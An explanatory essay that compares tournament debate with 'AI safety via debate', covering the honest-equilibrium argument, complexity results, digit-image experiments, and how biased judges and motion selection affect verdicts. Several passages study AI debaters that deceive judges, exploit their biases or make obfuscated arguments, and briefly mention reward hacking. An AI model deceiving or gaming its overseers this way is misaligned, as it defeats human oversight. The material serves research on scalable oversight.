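# Where competitive academic debate fails as an analogy for AI safety via debate

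## Competitive debate, AI debate and the comparison between them

AI safety via debate, or AI debate for short, is a proposal for training artificial intelligence systems by having two of them argue over a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Three researchers at OpenAI put it forward in 2018. Competitive debate is the school and university activity in which students argue for or against a set statement at tournaments, and judges pick a winner under fixed rules. In both, opposing speakers take turns and a third party decides between them. Some former tournament debaters now research AI debate, and according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one research team hired half of New York University's debate team for its experiments. So people often reason from one activity to the other, and they reach opposite conclusions.

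### AI debate

The proposal addresses scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on work too complicated for people to check. Developers often train a model by asking people to rate its behaviour, but the ratings are of little use when the raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a game for such cases. Two AI systems see a question, for instance whether to interview a certain job applicant, with her résumé attached. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same. The systems then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and the verdict serves as the training signal. In an example from a FAR.AI talk, *Adversarial Scalable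 Oversight for Truthfulness*, if the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small reward and the debater for B a small penalty. Over many rounds, training strengthens whatever behaviour wins. The two debaters are usually copies of one model, as in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and the judge can be a person or a weaker model that the developers trust. After training, the developers can skip the debate and ask the system for its answer.

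The scheme depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, they hope for an honest equilibrium, in which neither debater can gain by departing from honesty. They also wrote that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

Researchers have since developed AI debate well beyond a proposal. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes debate as one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight, and the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute has based one of its research agendas on the gaps listed in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Researchers have also used debate to train language models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking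 in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate makes models that learn from another model's feedback less prone to exploit flaws in the scoring. Its researchers left tasks that have no automatic check for later work, though they think this kind of oversight would be most valuable there.

### Two tournament formats

Policy debate is an American format in which two teams of two argue over a resolution, a statement that the government ought to do something. Schools across the United States debate the same resolution all year. The 2026–27 resolution is that the federal government should establish national health insurance. The affirmative team supports the resolution, generally by proposing a specific plan that falls under it, and the negative team attacks the plan. Both sides research the subject for months and read quotations from published sources aloud in the round.

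The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) sets the order and length of the speeches. Each of the four students gives an eight-minute constructive speech to lay out arguments and a five-minute rebuttal to contest arguments already made. After each constructive speech, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. The speeches and questioning take 64 minutes in total, and each team also has eight minutes of preparation time to use between speeches as it likes. The affirmative team speaks first and last.

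A policy debate judge may be a coach, a former debater or a volunteer who has never debated. The National Speech & Debate Association's guide *Judging Debate* asks judges to sit silently, take notes on the speeches and then fill in a ballot. On the ballot, the judge names a winning team, explains the decision by citing particular arguments from the round, and gives each student "speaker points", typically between 20 and 30, which are separate from the win. The association calls debates "fundamentally about persuasion" and warns judges to keep their own views on the topic out of the decision. NCFCA (2025), a league for home-schooled students, similarly asks judges to evaluate how well the teams debated each other, but it also wants them to weigh the quality of the evidence and would deny the win to a team that plainly deceives its opponents.

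A win in policy debate means that one team argued better than the other in that round. Every team argues both sides of the resolution during a tournament, so the same two students can win one round arguing for national health insurance and another arguing against it, without either judge making a mistake.

British Parliamentary debate is the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC). The rules described here come from WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), which WUDC last updated for its 2026 championships in Sofia. Each debate has four teams of two, with two teams supporting the motion (the statement under debate) and two opposing it. The organisers announce the motion and the teams' positions 15 minutes before the start. Until then, partners may talk only to each other and may use no electronic device except a stopwatch or an offline dictionary. Eight seven-minute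 speeches follow, alternating between the sides. During the middle five minutes of a speech, opponents may stand and offer a comment or question of up to 15 seconds, and the speaker chooses which offers to accept.

The two teams on each side must agree with each other while also competing. The team that speaks in the second half must make new arguments that are consistent with those of the first team on its side. The judges rank all four teams from first to fourth, awarding 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the points from the preliminary rounds (historically nine) decide which teams reach the knock-out stage. The points in each debate always total six, so one team can score higher only if another scores lower.

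A team places first by being the most persuasive about the things its side has to prove. WUDC asks judges to imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who reads the newspapers closely but has no specialist knowledge and no prior opinion on the motion. Being persuasive in this sense means giving plausible reasons and explaining them clearly and forcefully. Under the rules, style on its own earns nothing, and judges should give little or no credit to a wildly implausible claim. Otherwise, they keep to the material the debaters present.

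### Two inferences from tournaments to machines

The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that strong teams win whichever side they draw. A resolution and its denial cannot both be right, so a team that wins with each has beaten the true side at least once, if there was a true side. On this argument, the judges must have been rewarding technique, and an AI system that learns from such verdicts would learn technique too, and learn it very well if it were very capable. David Africa, a former parliamentary debating champion, took a related view in the 2026 forum exchange under *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, where he held that human formats show more about how debate fails than about its potential.

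In the post Africa was replying to, a former policy debater is optimistic about the comparison and argues that AI researchers should borrow from rules that tournaments have refined over decades. For example, the last speaker in a round could gain a large advantage by making a new argument that nobody has time to answer. Policy debate therefore forbids new arguments in all the rebuttals, and British Parliamentary forbids them in the closing summaries. A researcher whose AI debaters save their best point for the final turn has the same problem and could use the same remedy, which thousands of students have already tested by trying to get around it.

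Each inference holds only if tournaments and AI debate share the features that determine whether the true side wins. Sharing turn-taking and a judge is not enough. If technique wins tournaments because most resolutions have no settled answer, tournament results are weak evidence about a debate over a physics problem, where one side is wrong and may have to defend an equation that does not balance.

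The pessimistic inference also requires that technique beat truth when the debaters are equally skilled. A strong team that beats weaker teams from both sides has shown a gap in skill, which self-play is meant to close by having a model argue against a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues wanted matched debaters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Tournament results should worry them if the wrong side keeps winning when well-matched debaters argue over a question with a known answer.

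The optimistic inference assumes that a rule which improves a tournament also makes the verdict more accurate, but tournament organisers had other aims. The WUDC manual is meant to make debating and judging more consistent, fair, accessible and understandable, and a rule can do all of that without helping a judge determine what is true. Decades of use show that students can compete under the rules, but that use would test accuracy only if someone had compared the verdicts with correct answers.

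Either inference can fail without the other. If the pessimistic one fails, that removes one reason to doubt AI debate, but it is not evidence that AI debate works.

Four features bear most directly on whether truth wins, and the comparison has to be tested on each:

- A right answer: a verdict can be correct or incorrect only if the question has an answer that does not depend on how the debate went.
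- Incentives: what the debaters stand to gain, and whether they may choose their side, affects what they are willing to argue.
- Time: limits on speaking and preparation determine how many of an opponent's claims a debater can examine and answer.
- Reliable sources: a judge may or may not have something to check the debaters' statements against, such as a quotation that neither of them could have altered.

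Irving and colleagues noticed some of this and listed two differences from competitive debate. First, their debaters choose what to argue for and may both defend the same answer, whereas tournament debaters take the side they are given. Second, an AI debater can win by exposing a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, while competitive debaters lose credit for failing to respond to them all. Irving and colleagues needed the looser rule so that a short debate could follow a single line of disagreement through a very large number of possible arguments. They suspected that human judges would find the rule unintuitive and might need explicit instruction.

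Debaters choose their own sides in the training game proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), but in the paper's own experiment, which used images of handwritten digits, one player was designated honest and the other a liar. For trials with people, the paper recommends assigning sides at random, because two human debaters might otherwise both choose to tell the truth. Later experimenters have also mostly assigned answers, and have used questions whose answers were already known, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out. A debater in such an experiment can be in much the same position as a student assigned the weaker side of a resolution, with the large difference that the experimenters know which side is wrong.

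Despite the differences they listed, Irving and colleagues called existing adversarial debates between humans "a useful analogy". They singled out legal argument, in which experts explain the details of a case to judges or juries who have no knowledge of the field. They thought that understanding better when legal arguments do and don't lead to the truth would help in designing debates for machines.

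## Why honest debaters are supposed to win in the 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues hoped that a game with carefully chosen rules could come closer than a courtroom to guaranteeing that the truthful side wins. The judge tries to pick whichever debater said the most useful true thing, but the debaters earn a reward only for winning. The scheme therefore works only if honesty is the best way to win.

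The 2018 proposal claims that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so honest debaters should win. Suppose the two debaters, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, are equally skilled. If Alice gives a false answer, Bob can give the true one and refute hers, and he should win because his job is easier. If Alice gives the true answer and Bob contradicts it, he has to defend a lie and should lose. Both therefore do better by telling the truth, and once both are honest, neither can gain by switching to a lie. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and the proposal relies on it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up paper about the human side of the scheme, adds that ties would be common between strong players, because anyone who disagrees with a true statement loses.

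An equilibrium can exist without training reaching it or staying there. Irving and colleagues described one way for training to go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because neither tells any. One of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. Self-play had produced very strong Go and chess players, which gave the researchers some hope, but they knew of no theory showing that it must settle on optimal play.

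The argument also assumes that a liar eventually runs out of convincing things to say. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post on the theory of debate, concedes that if a dishonest player can keep arguing forever, a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. For some problems, we can show exactly how the liar runs out of convincing arguments.

### A lie about prime numbers

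One of these problems is counting the prime numbers up to some limit. Irving and colleagues used very large limits, but the same game works with 20. There are eight primes up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose Alice says there are nine. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but won't go through the whole range.

Alice has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The true counts are four for 1–10 and four for 11–20. If she gives those, the judge can see that they add up to eight, which contradicts her answer. So she must exaggerate at least one, for example by claiming four and five. Bob knows the true counts and challenges the second half, which Alice must now split in the same way.

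| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9 | 8 | 4 in 1–10, 5 in 11–20 |
| 11–20 | 5 | 4 | 3 in 11–15, 2 in 16–20 |
| 11–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 11–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | none possible |

All the judge has to decide is whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

Alice would still have lost if she had hidden the extra prime somewhere else. Whenever she splits a range for which her count is wrong, at least one of the new counts must be wrong too, so Bob always has something to challenge. If she had said eight and kept to the true counts, the debate would have ended at a number she was right about, whichever ranges Bob challenged.

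The judge did four additions and checked one number. Doubling the range adds one split, so a debate about the primes up to a million takes about 20 splits, and one about the primes of up to 100 binary digits takes about 100. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly a quadrillion steps for the larger range.

Bob's job is much harder than the judge's. He needs the true counts to know which half to challenge, and for the larger range he must have done the quadrillion steps or found some shortcut.

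### How one line of argument can settle a question

Most of the numbers up to 20 never came up in the debate, and Irving and colleagues thought debates in ordinary language could be short for the same reason. In their example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, she resigns and the answer is Bali.

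The debaters haven't discussed the beaches, the price of the flights or how warm Alaska gets in summer. All the possible points and replies form a tree with far too many branches to show to a person, and the debate followed a single path through it. That path is informative because the debaters chose their own moves. Alice wanted to win, so if she had known of a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have raised it. The failure of her best objection is evidence that her other objections would have failed too. Similarly, one game of Go between two strong players is evidence about which opening moves are good. A novice who could never have found those moves can still count the score at the end.

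This reasoning depends on the debaters' skill at predicting which arguments will win. If they predict badly, the path they take is weak evidence about the rest of the tree.

The honest debater's advantage also depends on both debaters continuing to defend their original answers. If Alice had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, she should have lost, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska and she had stopped defending Alaska. Irving and colleagues admitted that this rule would be unnatural in a conversation between people, who change their minds as they learn from each other. They were interested in the end of training, when both debaters already use the best arguments they have.

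For a similar reason, a debater can win by exposing a single flaw when the opponent's argument needs all its steps. Alice's correct count for 1–10 didn't help her, because her total was right only if both halves were.

Irving and colleagues saw two problems with letting a debater rebut one point and leave the rest unanswered, which students in tournaments can't safely do. First, suppose Bob makes one emotionally powerful point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. She should win, but a human judge may still believe the powerful one. Second, some good arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence and can survive the loss of one piece. The researchers suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. They wanted experiments before anyone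 relied on this, since people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

Debaters in the training game choose their own answers, so the rules never require anyone to fool the judge. Irving and colleagues also wanted to let a debater say that a question is too hard. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. The judge should reward Alice's answer only if she successfully defends it, because otherwise debaters would say that every question is too hard.

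### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues made the argument about trees precise with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, *H*, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question *q*.

If *H* has to answer by itself, it can solve the problems in a class called P. If Alice can hand it some evidence *x* to check, it can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, however hard they are to find. These form the class NP. Now let Bob reply with *y*. Alice is right if she has some *x* that stands up to every *y* Bob might choose:

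∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each extra turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀) to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. PSPACE contains all of NP, and complexity theorists believe it is much larger. It includes counting primes, playing perfectly in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical system for exponentially many steps.

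In theory, a judge can get correct answers to problems far beyond its own ability. The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning each debater always finds its best statement, however much computation that takes. It also assumes that the judge is limited but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues listed both as simplifications, called the result an analogy, and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

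Later theorists have concentrated on the proposal's assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. A debater with unlimited power can find the flaw in any false argument, but a real debater may not. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's debates over physics problems in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the danger of obfuscated arguments. An honest debater may know that such an argument has a flaw but be unable to say where.

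In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, even if the liar has no limit. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that such games exist for problems whose solutions people could verify with enough careful work. They also allowed for human judges who answer somewhat at random, and they kept the number of questions for people constant however long the computation is. For example, people checking a drafted contract would read a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever its length. However, the debaters must be able to write out their whole reasoning in a form that people could check, which gives up much of the brevity of the 2018 game.

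*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that avoids this. The second debater assigns probabilities to the first debater's claims and doesn't need to locate the flaw. But the protocol rejects arguments whose conclusions depend on very small changes in those probabilities.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of problems with a simpler game, which also shows how to handle an argument built from many pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice defends a claim by saying that 66 of the 99 published papers on the subject support it. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. If she claims a bare majority of 50, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and Bob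 might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors.

The process can repeat at several levels, as when papers depend on datasets and datasets depend on measurements. With three levels of 99 items, Bob would have 970,299 items to check, but one pass of random picks has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false item, so a few hundred passes would almost certainly find one. Following the rules honestly is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee applies to each question separately, while prover-estimator debate guarantees only that honesty wins on average over many questions.

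The judge's workload can also be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a game in which Alice writes down every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a computation of a million steps, this means reading about 23 bits. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover.

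These results rest on more realistic assumptions about the debaters than the 2018 theorem did, or require less of the judge. They do much less to address the problem of a judge who consistently errs in the same direction.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

AI systems in 2018 could not hold a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network they had trained to guess a digit from a few of its inked pixels, chosen at random. With six pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time.

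In the debate, both players saw the whole image, but the judge saw only the inked pixels they took turns revealing. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The researchers ran the game with four pixels and with six. They also ran it with and without a rule that the liar must name a digit at the start and stick to it.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, no commitment | Honest player wins, with commitment |
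|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a large difference. A liar who hasn't named a digit can first make a 5 look like a 6, switch to an 8 if the honest player's pixels rule out the 6, and win if the judge settles on any wrong digit. Committing to a digit prevents this, but it also makes the judge's task easier by leaving two digits to compare instead of ten, so some of the improvement over 59.4% comes from the scoring. On the other hand, the researchers favored the liar by playing every image against all nine possible lies and counting it as a loss for honesty if any one succeeded.

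The players chose each move by search rather than by a learned strategy, trying 10,000 continuations and using the judge network to evaluate how each would end. They could therefore explore all of the judge's weaknesses and play close to optimally, but the honest player still usually won. Irving and colleagues explained in their announcement that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than pixels that make a convincing case for a lie.

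That is a fact about images of digits, and it had exceptions even there. The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a 5 has much of its ink where an 8 does. The best proof that it isn't an 8 would be a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the players could reveal only inked pixels. The researchers thought this restriction probably explained the pattern, so the rules about evidence can affect which lies work.

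Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the digit game into a general mathematical model. Their debaters take turns revealing single features of the world to a judge who updates perfectly on each one. The verdict is accurate if each debater has enough turns to reveal every feature that matters to the question, because then either of them can show the judge everything. With fewer turns, the verdict may be badly wrong, even though the judge has no biases and neither debater has lied. The model makes short debates look less reliable than the prime-counting game does, because a debater can't make a claim about a whole group of features for the other to challenge. Alice's lie about the primes was easy to trace because she had to commit to a count for each half.

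### Evidence that cannot be a lie

The players in the digit game could mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to show, but they couldn't alter the pixels. Irving and colleagues made this a general condition. If a question involves more material than the judge can read, such as a huge photograph of the sky or the whole internet, the debaters may show the judge small parts of it, but those parts must be genuine. Otherwise the judge has no evidence to decide with. If two debaters have seen the result of a coin flip and disagree about it, their arguments can't help a judge who never sees the coin work out who is right.

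An honest debater can persuade a judge with very little direct evidence. "AI safety via debate" describes a website built for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it in ordinary language before a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says truthfully that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass that the dog is lying in. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below that spot. Bob now needs another lie that fits everything he has already said, and eventually the two of them disagree about the colour of one pixel, which Alice can reveal. Often neither debater needs to reveal a pixel. Bob could use his to expose Alice if she lied about a colour, so the judge can believe her when he doesn't.

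The honest player usually won when the researchers played this game informally. They didn't treat this as a finding, partly because people are bad at lying quickly. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to list as many details of the picture as possible, since a dishonest person would struggle to invent them in time, but an AI system might have no trouble doing so.

### Judges who prefer the lie

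The judge may believe the liar even when the honest debater offers genuine evidence and a correct refutation. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Irving and colleagues had themselves warned that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, so if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind.

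*Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, a forum post that summarises a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes this into a general objection by comparing debate with an efficient market. If people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get, competition between sellers still pushes the price down to what a lollipop costs to make. The market is working efficiently, but people buy too many lollipops. Similarly, competition between debaters ensures that the judge hears the most persuasive arguments available. If a judge finds some falsehood more persuasive than the best reply to it, skilled debaters will find and use it. The post concludes that debate is reliable only if there are no such cases, or too few to matter. It expresses doubt that people are such good judges.

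Giving the debaters equal skill doesn't solve this, because the advantage comes from a debater's position rather than skill. More training makes the problem worse, since it gives debaters more chances to discover which misleading arguments persuade the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that when AI systems do safety research, the pressure to satisfy human reviewers leaves behind the mistakes those reviewers are least likely to catch.

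Unlike lollipop sellers, who all profit from their customers' mistake, the honest side in a debate loses by the judge's bias and has every reason to point it out. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* therefore replies that a biased judge who is willing to adjust on learning of the bias could still reach unbiased verdicts, because an honest debater would reveal it. A judge who clings to the bias would end up worse than before, because the winning debater would reinforce it. On this view, debate amplifies both the strengths and the weaknesses of judges, so it works for those above some threshold of ability and fails for those below. The paper offers this as an intuition, and allows that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If the reply is right, only biases that persist after being pointed out are dangerous. Nobody knows how common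 those are on the questions people most want AI systems to answer.

The 2018 paper proposes ways to reduce judging errors, including majority votes among several judges, tests to select better judges, training, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. A majority vote cancels errors that differ from one judge to the next, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the judges share, and can make the wrong verdict more likely.

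*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK's AI Security Institute, instead changes the rules of the game. Alice argues for a claim and Bob against it, and Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small fraction of questions, ε. Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold up even if the judge were wrong about any set of questions of that size. The post identifies a weakness in this approach. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but the debaters could steer the argument towards those questions. A reader also asked how to choose ε without correct answers to check the judges against. One reply was to have teams of experts spend much longer on some of the questions. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, which bases the safety margin on what keeps debate useful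 rather than on how often people are wrong.

There is some evidence that debate can correct people who start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compares debates between two AI advisers with advice from a single one. Judges were 10% more accurate overall with debate. The gain was 15.2% for judges with mainstream beliefs, but only 4.7% for sceptical judges who had misjudged the claims at first.

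The effect of debate also varies among AI judges. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the fall was not statistically significant. The two models started with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's accuracy before a debate may be a poor predictor of whether debate will help.

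Results like these address the objection only to the extent that the debaters had a chance to learn their judges' weaknesses. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find that honesty wins, even though more practised debaters would have learned to lie successfully. It recommends letting debaters practise against each other and selecting those who win most often, which is roughly what tournaments do. But it also requires questions whose correct answers the experimenters know independently of the debate, since otherwise they can't tell whether the winner was honest.

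## Judging a parliamentary motion that has no right answer

Tournament motions rarely have a right answer. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), a study of debaters' beliefs at four tournaments, gives the example "This house regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement", which students have debated in the British Parliamentary format. Freedom of movement is the right of EU citizens to live and work in any member state. The two Government teams argue that introducing it was a mistake, and the two Opposition teams defend it.

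### What the judge has to decide

By convention, teams debating a "regrets" motion argue about whether the world would have been better without the thing in question. Suppose the Government teams argue that freedom of movement drew doctors out of the poorer member states, and that resentment of immigration helped cause Brexit. The Opposition teams reply that millions of people found better-paid work abroad, and that many of the doctors would have emigrated anyway.

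A researcher could look up how many doctors left Romania. Estimating how many would have left without freedom of movement is harder, because nobody can observe a Europe that never introduced it. Even people who agree on all the facts about both cases can disagree about how much a Romanian patient's longer wait should count against a Romanian doctor's higher salary.

The first edition of the WUDC manual (2015) treats the standard for a good policy as something for the teams to argue about, so judges are not supposed to settle it themselves. A judge who thinks that only consequences matter must not apply that view unless a team has argued for it or all the teams accept it. If the Opposition persuades the judge that people have a right to live where they like, the Government's points about doctors lose much of their force. If the teams in another room agree to consider only the economic effects,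 the same points could win there, and both judges will have followed the rules.

The judge also has to decide as the "ordinary intelligent voter" would. Sophistry, deception and logical fallacies never convince this voter, who can follow a sophisticated argument on any subject once someone explains it. WUDC admits that such a person is "quite unlike most, or perhaps any, real world people", so a sceptic can't check a verdict by asking real voters. WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 but kept this standard.

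### False claims that nobody challenges

Judges may use common knowledge, such as that Russia is a major oil producer, but not their own expertise. *Judge Training*, a set of slides from the 2023 World Schools Debating Championships, gives the example of a team that says the UK produced a million electric cars last year, which the other team doesn't dispute. A judge who works in the field knows that the true figure is 39,000, but may not reject the argument for that reason.

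The rule makes the contest fairer. If judges used their expertise, a team's result would depend on which judge the organisers sent to the room. But the rule also lets a judge knowingly give credit for a number that is about 25 times too large. An AI debate judge, whose job is to reward true information, has no reason to do this.

Judges disagree about where common knowledge ends. In the blog post *Parliamentary Debating*, Fajri Muhammadin recalls judging a debate in Indonesia about whether courts should recognise prenuptial agreements. One team said that without such an agreement a judge would have no basis for a decision. As a law student, Muhammadin knew that Indonesian judges could draw on customary law, Islamic law or the civil code, but he kept this out of his verdict. At another Indonesian tournament, a team said that cutting carbon emissions in one country would not reduce emissions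 globally. Their opponents didn't challenge this, but the judge penalised the team for an error that he thought any reasonable person would notice. The team complained that the judge had interfered, and they had a point, since an economist could defend the claim by arguing that factories would move abroad.

The rule against crediting wildly implausible claims protects only against lies that a newspaper reader would spot without help.

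### Motions that either side can win

Organisers try to avoid motions on which one side is plainly right. The first item on WUDC's checklist for setting motions is whether Government and Opposition teams are equally likely to win. Organisers should consider this at every level of skill, because a motion that is balanced for novices may favour one side among experienced teams. They should also be wary of assuming that a powerful argument has "an answer", which may be hard to find or explain. A motion can also fail if there is an obviously better compromise, since the Opposition could propose it and win easily. According to Schwardmann and colleagues, the chief adjudicators who set the freedom of movement motion also aimed for balance.

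American policy debate also has written criteria. The National Federation of State High School Associations (NFHS) organises the choice of the yearly resolution. Its *Debatability Roundtables* (2025) lists questions to consider when choosing, including a set about balance. Others cover whether the topic will challenge advanced debaters while remaining understandable to novices, whether new issues will arise during the year, and whether events might make the topic meaningless before the debates begin. State associations and national debating organisations then vote on a shortlist. NFHS's *Five Suggested Debate Topics for 2025-26* included a proposal that the federal government should significantly increase its exploration or development of the Arctic.

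These criteria are sensible for a competition, since nobody wants to lose a round because of the side they were assigned. But they exclude the questions that would best show whether truth helps a debater. For example, "This house believes that the Earth is flat" would be a terrible competition motion but a useful test, because if good teams often won while defending it, something would be badly wrong with the judging.

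An example with invented numbers shows how much the selection can hide. Suppose organisers are considering 100 motions, each with a right answer that they don't know. Equally skilled teams debate each motion ten times. On 50 of the motions, each side wins five debates. On the other 50, one side wins nine out of ten.

The lopsided results have two possible explanations. The side that wins nine times may always be the right one, because true claims are easier to defend. Or it may be the side with the more moving story, which is right on only 25 of the 50 motions. The organisers now drop every motion that one side wins at least 80% of the time.

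| What decides the lopsided motions | Debates the right side wins, all 100 motions | Debates the right side wins, remaining 50 motions |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 700 of 1,000 | 250 of 500 |
| A moving story | 500 of 1,000 | 250 of 500 |

If organisers remove every motion on which judges can recognise the truth, the results on the remaining motions will be the same whether truth is a great help to debaters or no help at all. Somebody who saw only those results might conclude that judges can't recognise the truth, even if they could on the motions that were removed.

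Organisers have to predict how balanced a motion will be, and WUDC acknowledges that they sometimes get it wrong, so some lopsided motions reach tournaments. If the Government wins 80% of the debates on such a motion, its case was probably easier to argue, but nobody can tell whether truth made it easier without knowing whether the Government was right.

The selection effect weakens the pessimistic argument that strong teams win whichever side they draw. The organisers chose motions that a good team could win from either side, so when strong teams win from both sides, this mainly shows that the organisers succeeded in choosing such motions.

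### Comparing judges with one another

When a motion has no right answer, researchers can measure a judge only against other judges. Researchers did this in 2014 to find out whether experienced judges decide as an educated, intelligent person would. They studied the round robin that Hobart and William Smith Colleges in New York State hosts for 16 of the world's best British Parliamentary teams. Thirteen of the 16 or so judges had been selected to judge knock-out rounds at a world championship.

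The researchers also recruited 40 people from the colleges who had no experience of competitive public speaking, and gave them about half an hour of neutral instructions. Panels of three lay judges watched the 20 preliminary debates alongside the experienced panels. Every judge wrote down a ranking before discussing the debate. The lay judges then had 15 minutes in a separate room to agree on a ranking.

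Four teams make six pairs. To compare two rankings, the researchers counted the pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0, reversed rankings score 6, and two random rankings score 3 on average.

The lay and experienced panels differed by 0 or 1 in 44% of cases and by 2 in another 28%. They never differed by 5 or 6. The lay panels agreed with the experienced panels slightly more closely than experienced judges on the same panel agreed with each other.

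That is partly because the experienced judges disagreed so much. Before discussion, the three judges in a room never all had the same ranking. The total difference between rankings within a panel, on a scale from 0 to 12, averaged 5.9 for experienced judges, 6.5 for lay judges and 8.9 for random rankings. The gap between experienced and lay judges was not statistically significant.

Even modest disagreements affected who qualified for the final. The lay judges would have ranked the same team first, and another of the four finalists would have qualified only on a tie-break. The other two would have come eighth and ninth.

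None of this shows which panels judged better. Two panels may agree because both recognised the stronger arguments, or because the same confident speaker impressed them both. If they disagree and a correct ranking exists, at least one panel is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. We can't assume the lay judges are right just because they are the ordinary intelligent people the experts are supposed to imitate. The voter in the manual is never taken in by sophistry, and a defender of the experts could always say that the lay judges had been.

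The researchers also couldn't tell whether discussion improved the judges' rankings. Experienced judges changed their first rankings by 1.8 pairs on average, compared with 1.3 for lay judges, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggested that the experts' discussions may have produced deeper insights into the debate, or that the experts may have talked themselves out of more accurate first impressions. In an experiment with a known answer, they could have checked whether the judges were right more often before or after the discussion.

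Some faults in judging can be detected even when a motion has no right answer. Both kinds of judge tended to favour the closing Opposition team, which speaks last, and to mark down the opening Government team, which speaks first. The same pattern appeared in seven years of results from the round robin and at the 2014 world championships. Teams change positions from round to round, so the pattern probably comes from the positions rather than the quality of the teams. The lay judges showed it more strongly, which suggests it isn't just a habit of the debating community.

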